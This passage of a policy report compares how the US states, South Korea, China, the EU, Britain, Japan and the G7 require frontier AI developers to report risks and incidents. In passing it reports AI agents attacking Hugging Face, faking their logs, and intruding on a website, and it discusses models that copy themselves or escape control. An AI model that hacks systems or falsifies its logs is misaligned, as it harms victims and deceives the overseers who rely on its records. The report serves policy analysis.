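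Even if Congress agreed on a bill quickly, there would be few federal reports in 2027. If it enacted the July version of the FRONTIER Act on 1 March 2027, model reports could begin immediately, but officials would have until 28 August to set up the system for incident reports, and developers would have until March 2028 to publish their frameworks. If it enacted the SAFE AI Act on the same date, most of that act's requirements would begin in September 2028.

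## How the duties compare across countries

American developers that sell abroad already answer to foreign governments, whatever Congress decides. South Korea's law resembles those of the American states. China requires companies to register before they offer a chatbot to the public. Britain, Japan and the G7 rely mostly on cooperation.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties for frontier AI came after the EU's, which had applied since August 2025, and California's, which had applied for three weeks. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that officials nevertheless called South Korea's duties a world first. Most of the Act is about other things. Its contents list has 17 articles on developing AI technology and industry and one, Article 32, on frontier safety (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026).

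According to the Korean news report *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026), Article 32 applies only to a system that meets all three of its conditions. The system's cumulative training compute must be at least 10^26 operations, it must use state-of-the-art technology, and it must pose a risk of widespread and serious effects on life, physical safety and fundamental rights. The company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and handle accidents, and submit the results to the science minister. The third condition is awkward because a company must judge its system to be dangerous before it has a duty to assess the danger.

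The ministry sets the details in a separate notice. A draft from September 2025 gave companies three months to submit their first results after confirming that a system was covered, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. After that, they would have filed every year and reported any material change or new risk within one month. The three-month deadline did not depend on the release date, so a model could have been on sale for weeks before the ministry received its first results.

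A new draft in August 2026 added strict deadlines for reporting accidents, described in BSA's *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026), a submission by a software industry group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft. A company would have to report an accident within 24 hours of learning of it. It would have to describe its first response within seven days of that report. Within 15 days of the same report, it would have to explain the cause, the damage, how it had removed any remaining risk and how it would prevent a repeat.

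BSA objects that 15 days is too short, and the Hugging Face case supports that objection. It was more than a month after the attack when investigators reported that OpenAI's agents had faked their logs. BSA also wants the 24-hour deadline to start running only when a company has confirmed an accident. That is a worse idea, because a slow investigation would then delay the report, as it can in California.

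BSA objects to the definition of an accident, which includes any assessed risk to fundamental rights that comes true. The Korean constitution lists privacy, property and the choice of occupation among those rights, so even a fairly minor error might count. BSA warns that companies could respond by assessing fewer risks, because a risk they never assessed could not become a reportable accident.

The ministry can inspect a company's offices, demand documents and order it to stop a breach. But the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $21,000, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. The forum's list of breaches that can be fined includes ignoring a corrective order but does not include failing to submit safety results, so a company that submitted nothing would apparently risk a fine only if it also defied an order. The ministry is also deferring investigations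 and fines for at least a year, except in serious cases such as deaths, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for US exporters.

Korea's law covers foreign companies whose activities affect the Korean market or users in Korea. A company without a Korean office must appoint a local representative if its yearly revenue reaches 1 trillion won (about $662 million), its revenue from AI services reaches 10 billion won, or it averages a million Korean users a day. The representative submits the safety results on the company's behalf.

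The public gets much less information in Korea than in California, because Article 32 sends the results to the ministry. Korea's AI Safety Institute may fill part of the gap. In June 2026 it decided to start publishing its own model evaluations, which it had kept private since its launch in November 2024 (이, 2026, *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*).

### China

China does not yet have a law written for frontier models. Developers' main duties there come from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in 2023. A company whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register with the administration, whatever the size of its model. The documents it files include its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a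 set of test questions. In practice, a company waits for officials to accept its filing before it launches, so registration in China is much more like a licence than registration in New York is.

The assessment mainly covers what a chatbot says. The standard that companies use, first issued in 2024, lists 31 risks, including violations of "core socialist values", discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. Testers put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and 90% of the answers must be acceptable. A regulator of political speech might tolerate 100 bad answers in 1,000, but that would be alarming in a test of weapons advice. The 2024 text also told companies to watch for models that can deceive people or copy themselves, and for the use of AI to make biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test for any of these risks.

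The Interim Measures exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China. They would therefore not have covered a Chinese counterpart of the unreleased OpenAI model that helped attack Hugging Face.

China's deadlines for reporting accidents are the shortest of any country compared here. Under cybersecurity rules in force since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a serious incident, and most other network operators have four. A loss above 5 million yuan, roughly $700,000, makes an incident serious. The rules cover damage to an operator's own network. If an AI agent broke into another company's servers and did $3 million of damage, the victim would have to report it within four hours, but the agent's developer apparently would not have to report it unless its own systems were also damaged.

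The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which China's cybersecurity standards committee and national computer emergency centre published in September 2025, covers loss of control and weapons more fully. It warns that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and seek power, and that extremists could use models to learn how to make nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The framework is guidance, so it does not require companies to report on these dangers.

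On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the news site ifeng reported. Unlike the Interim Measures, such standards could apply to a model before its launch.

### Britain, Japan and the G7

Britain has no frontier AI statute, although the Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election. Developers voluntarily give the AI Security Institute access to models, often before release, and its staff test whether the models can hack, act autonomously or help with chemical or biological weapons.

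A government can learn more from Britain's testing than from a compulsory report, because institute staff choose the tasks and see the transcripts, while an official in California reads a summary that the company wrote. But the institute learns only about what it can test. No law requires developers to tell it how they guard their model weights, what they do with models they keep in-house, or when an accident has happened. Developers can also decline to take part.

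Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, directs companies to cooperate with government measures. It lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI and offer advice, but includes no fines. The practical detail is in guidance such as the Japan AI Safety Institute's evaluation guide, *AI セーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* (2026), which the institute revised in July to cover agents. Developers may consult the guide but do not have to report their evaluation results to anyone. Japan has since adopted a code of principles for companies that develop or provide generative AI, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026).

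Japan has had more influence on reporting through the G7. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 agreed the Hiroshima code of conduct, in which it asks developers of advanced AI to assess CBRN risks, offensive cyber abilities and the risk of models "self-replicating", and to secure their models' weights. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, turned the code into a questionnaire in February 2025 and publishes the companies' answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The OECD does not verify the answers, so a company can describe its tests favourably and leave out the results.

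Companies do not always keep promises of this kind. In May 2024, 20 leading developers signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included publishing a safety framework. CSIS cites a tracker by the Midas Project in which Anthropic got a B– and other leading developers got a C or worse.

Australia plans to move from voluntary to compulsory reporting. In September 2026 OpenAI told the government that an agent had intruded on one of its websites, and the government judged that the company had disclosed too little. Two months later the government announced plans for compulsory incident reports, independent assessments and a new regulator, as 김 reports. It has not decided when the law will start or which companies it will cover.

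### The regimes side by side

In the table, "named" means a text mentions the danger itself, and "broader term" means a wider phrase would include it. The US federal row describes the voluntary testing agreements that CAISI has with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. China has two rows because its binding rules and its guidance differ so much.

| Regime | Self-replication or loss of control | Autonomous action and cyberattack | CBRN weapons | Security of weights | Who receives the report | Binding or voluntary |
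|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | Broader term | Named | Named | Absent | CAISI | Voluntary |
| California | Named | Named | Named | Named | Public; Office of Emergency Services | Binding |
| New York | Named | Named | Named | Named | Public; DIGIT | Binding from January 2027 |
| Illinois | Named | Named | Named | Named | Public; emergency management agency; attorney general | Binding from January 2027, in part from 2028 |
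| EU | Named | Named | Named | Named | AI Office; public summaries where needed | Act binding, Code voluntary |
| China, service and network rules | Absent | Broader term | Broader term | Broader term | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | Binding |
| China, Framework 2.0 | Named | Named | Named, except radiological | Named | Nobody | Voluntary |
| South Korea | Broader term | Broader term | Broader term | Broader term | Ministry of Science and ICT | Binding, most fines deferred |
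| Japan | Broader term | Broader term | Broader term | Broader term | No routine recipient | Duty to cooperate, no fines |
| United Kingdom | Named | Named | Named | Broader term | AI Security Institute | Voluntary |
| G7 code | Named | Named | Named | Named | OECD, which publishes the answers | Voluntary |

The American states and the EU name much the same dangers. CSIS attributes this to the people involved more than to countries copying the EU. The same few companies, academics and campaign groups worked on most of these texts at around the same time. Rishi Bommasani, for example, co-wrote the report that California's legislators drew on and was vice-chair of a working group for the EU Code. So the overlap is weak evidence that each legislature independently arrived at the right list.

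South Korean officials have considered more of these risks than the country's row suggests. Korea AISI (2025) listed loss of control, cyber intrusion and CBRN information among the risks of general-purpose AI, and the Act gives the institute the job of supporting work under Article 32. But a company that left weapons out of its submission could point out that the Act does not mention them.

Only voluntary texts list self-replication as a separate danger rather than as part of loss of control. The governments that have given self-replication the most thought have mostly not required anyone to report on it.

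### The same words, different duties

California and South Korea use the same figure, 10^26 operations, but count differently. The Korean draft includes all computing related to training, including the preparation of data, and lets companies leave out work that did not materially improve the model. California's law mentions the original training run and later modifications. Suppose a company spends 9.5 × 10^25 operations on training and another 0.6 × 10^25 on preparing the data:

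9.5 × 10^25 + 0.6 × 10^25 = 1.01 × 10^26.

The model is above the Korean threshold but arguably below California's.

The meaning of "loss of control" varies more. The EU Code makes it a risk that companies must assess before anything has happened. California treats it as a reportable incident only if it injures or kills someone, and China's framework describes it as a possible future in which AI competes with people for power. A company could therefore use the term for a test result in one report, an accident in another and a forecast in a third.

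The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and Chinese officials use it for political content as well as for hacking. When a Chinese company says that its model has passed a security assessment, that doesn't necessarily mean anyone tested it for dangerous abilities.

### What no government receives

No binding rule in the table requires a company to file a report because of a near miss alone. South Korea's draft covers risks that have materialized, and the EU and the American states also require a report only after a serious event, except for certain kinds of deception.

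Governments also learn little about models that companies use only internally. The three American states ask only for summaries of the assessments of internal use that a company chose to make. None of the other governments requires a separate periodic report on internal use, and none has officials routinely test a model before the company's staff start using it.

The rules also cover small models poorly. China registers services built on small models but mostly checks the services' content, while the American, European and Korean rules generally apply only to models trained with far more compute than the small models that can already copy themselves.

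No government receives comparable reports from both American and Chinese developers. The US and Chinese governments can each ask their own companies about weight security or automated research, but neither can compare the answers with those from the other country's companies. Each has to guess how close the other's companies are to a dangerous ability, which makes it harder to judge whether slowing down would be safe.

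### One company, three regulators

Suppose a Californian company with $20 billion in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and sells it in California, the EU and South Korea. The EU model report would be its most useful single document, because it is the fullest. The company could shorten it into California's public transparency report and submit most of the same analysis in South Korea.

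The report would need two additions. For California, it should cover serious crimes that a model commits without human oversight, which the Code's four main risks don't fully include. For South Korea, it should explain the effects on fundamental rights, which a report focused on weapons and hacking might barely mention.

Several duties would still remain:

- a public safety framework, which California can hold the company to;
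- confidential summaries of internal use for California, normally every three months;
- updates for the EU, usually every six months, and yearly results for South Korea if the ministry keeps its 2025 timetable;
- a Korean representative, if the company has no office there;
- separate incident reports.

Incident reporting is the hardest duty to combine across countries. If the model escaped control and killed someone, the company would have 24 hours to report it under the Korean draft, ten days in the EU and 15 days in California, or 24 hours in California if more lives were in imminent danger. A short notice to all three within 24 hours, with details to follow, would meet every deadline. If a thief copied the weights and nobody was hurt, the EU would expect a report within five days, California would not require one, and South Korea probably wouldn't either, since its draft is about malfunctions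 and harm to people. The company could still tell all three, though its lawyers might advise against making reports that aren't required.

### Recognising each other's reports

Governments could save companies some of this work through mutual recognition, in which one regulator accepts a report, test or audit that a company prepared for another. Since 2017, for example, drug regulators in the United States and the EU have been able to rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories instead of repeating them. This works because both inspect against similar manufacturing standards and have agreed to protect confidential findings.

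AI regulators have no similar standard for a good test of self-replication or weapons uplift. They could more easily accept each other's factual findings than each other's judgements about risk. A Korean official could accept a European count of how often a model copied itself under stated conditions and still disagree with a European official about whether the risk was acceptable.

Existing rules take a small step toward aligning these duties. SB 53 allows California's Office of Emergency Services to accept an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting, but has no similar provision for foreign rules. Baker Botts notes that the Korean drafts of 2025 matched their requirements to the EU AI Act and a NIST risk framework. The draft decree also gave companies credit for similar steps taken under other laws, but only for AI in sensitive areas such as healthcare and hiring.

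Secrecy is a serious obstacle to sharing full reports on weight security, because each regulator that holds a copy gives spies another place to steal it. If each agency had, say, a 2% chance of a leak in a given year, ten agencies with independent risks would have about an 18% chance of at least one. Regulators could exchange test results but leave the security chapter with a single agency, which would confirm to the others that it had checked the measures.

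Rivalry between countries is harder to address through the design of reporting rules. On 12 June 2026, according to CSIS, the US government issued an export-control directive that blocked people who were not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. British officials were testing Mythos 5 the next month, so the block cannot have stayed total. Even so, an ally that relies on testing American models has to consider that the US government might cut off its access.

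Cooperation with China is mostly limited to science. China, like more than 30 other governments and international bodies, nominated a member of the expert panel for the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Bengio (2026). The panel gives technical feedback and does not endorse any particular policy. Nine countries and the EU formed a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, and its members have run joint tests, but China does not belong to it.

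Governments might still agree to a much narrower exchange. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, they adopted a convention that requires them to notify others of nuclear accidents that could spread radiation across borders. The United States and the Soviet Union joined during the Cold War because the convention did not require them to reveal their weapons. A similar agreement on AI could cover a model that copies itself onto computers in other countries, and require the government that discovers it to explain how to detect and remove the copies. But neither Washington nor Beijing has a binding rule that clearly requires developers to report such an event, so either government might learn of it from the victims.
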